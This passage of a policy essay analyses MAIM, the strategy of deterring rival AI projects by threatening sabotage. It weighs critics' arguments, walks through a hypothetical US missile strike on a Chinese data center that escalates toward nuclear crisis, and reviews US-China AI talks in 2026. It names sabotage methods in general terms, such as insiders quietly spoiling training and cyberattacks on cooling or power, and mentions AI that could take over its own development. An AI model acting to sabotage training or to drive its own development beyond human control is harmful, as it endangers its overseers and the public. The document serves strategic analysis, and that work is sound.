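Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list increasingly drastic methods of sabotage. Insiders or hackers could quietly spoil a model's training, open cyberattacks could disable a data center's cooling or power, and missiles could destroy it, though they think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. One of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat isn't credible, because neither the United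 States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

That seems too strong for a single data center, which could be out of action for months after losing its power transformers. It is more convincing for a whole country, where companies can store copies of an unfinished model and resume training elsewhere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising strategy that would slow both sides, but doubts that it could halt progress for good. It also warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, states could threaten only a ballistic attack. Companies have good reasons to protect their models from theft, so their sensible security measures could make the threat more dangerous.

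A government also has difficulty showing in advance how it could sabotage a rival. It can parade a missile, but if it reveals that it has bribed an engineer or found a flaw in the cooling software, the rival will fire the engineer and fix the flaw. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to announce how they would escalate. A rival would then know what to fear, but the announcement would not prove that the sabotage would work.

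### Preventing instead of retaliating

A government deciding whether to attack a rival's project must weigh risks much as the two claimants to the island did. Suppose it would lose 50 points if the rival became dominant and 100 in a nuclear war. An attack has a 60 percent chance of stopping the project and a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, so the risk of war adds an expected loss of 5 points. Attacking reduces the government's total expected loss only if the project has more than about a 17 percent chance of bringing dominance. With the agency's suspicion at about 17 percent, the government would be almost evenly torn.

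The rival has to guess that estimate. If it guesses 10 percent when the other side's estimate is 25 percent, it will keep building and the attack will come as a surprise.

Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than a threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Both sides would recognize a nuclear explosion on a city, but AI may improve a little every week, with no single day on which its development becomes a bid for dominance. A nuclear threat also succeeds if nobody ever carries it out, while a state may have to repeat its sabotage whenever the rival rebuilds. Ten attacks with a 5 percent risk of nuclear war each would carry a total risk of about 40 percent.

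The forum post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* uses game theory to argue that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change as long as the other kept to its own), and that the resulting uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. Governments can be cautious without an exact equilibrium, but the worry about miscalculation is sound.

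Deterrence also depends on how much the first country to build superintelligence would gain. Wildeford's summary of the theory in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* begins with the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. If the first country would gain only a year or two's advantage, few governments would risk a nuclear war to prevent that.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage a project they feared even without a theory of deterrence, and that the right measures could turn these threats into a more stable form of deterrence. This is the best argument for MAIM, since a rule that both sides understand is safer than an improvised attack. But it assumes that governments would risk such sabotage, and the closest precedents suggest they would not.

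Between 1945 and 1949 several American generals and writers wanted to stop the Soviet bomb by force. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a 1949 book by the military analyst George Eliot, who wanted the United States to threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The United States did not attack, partly because the public was tired of war. Since then Israel has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the United States has bombed enrichment plants in Iran. Iraq, Syria and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both can.

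### A strike on a data center

Suppose American intelligence concludes that a data center in Gansu, in western China, will soon let AI take over its own development. Hackers fail to get in because the center's operators have cut it off from the internet. The president orders bombers to destroy it with conventional cruise missiles. Other aircraft first hit several air-defense radars to clear the bombers' path.

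Chinese officers see the radars go silent and the missiles heading inland. One of China's new missile silo fields is also in Gansu, so the officers cannot be sure what the target is. They also cannot tell whether the warheads are nuclear. If the data center also runs software that combines China's warning data, their screens will fail when the missiles land.

China's leaders would have strong reasons to wait. A few dozen cruise missiles could not destroy all their mobile launchers and submarines, and they have promised never to use nuclear weapons first. They would more likely send the mobile launchers out of their garages to protect them. American satellites would detect this within hours, and software might classify it as preparation for a nuclear launch. The president would then have to decide whether to attack the launchers before they could fire.

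Even if both sides got through that night, China would want to retaliate in kind. Cheyenne, Wyoming, has large data centers and a Minuteman nuclear missile base. Although neither government would have wanted a nuclear war at any point, American officers could soon be trying to work out whether incoming Chinese missiles were aimed at the data centers or the base.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building data centers far from cities, which would spare civilians if the centers were attacked. But missile silos are also built on empty land, so this could put data centers near them. It would be safer to keep data centers away from nuclear forces as well, and never to run nuclear warning software in a building that a rival might want to destroy.

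### Where governments stand

The United States and China first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in California. When their officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap." By May 2026 both governments had become alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, and they again discussed an emergency channel.

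In September the United States and China agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

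The United States and China still have to decide what counts as an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

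The November summit in Shenzhen added little that anyone could enforce. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the talks, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that their understanding on human involvement in military AI appears in no written statement from the talks. Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" in Shenzhen. Nothing the two presidents announced goes as far as the international coordination Amodei had proposed.

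Washington is limiting China's computing power unilaterally. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the most advanced chip China can buy under license is Nvidia's H200, and that China has ordered few because it is trying to build its own. These limits may preserve the American lead, but they could also make a later inspection agreement harder to reach. Sellers have a record of every licensed chip, but inspectors would have to rely on China to declare the chips it made or smuggled in.

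The incident channel could be most useful when nobody has attacked anyone. Suppose a fire shuts down China's largest data center during an important training run. If Beijing suspected sabotage, an American official could call to deny it and offer information that might help find the cause. The denial would be much less credible if Washington had already announced that it would sabotage such projects.
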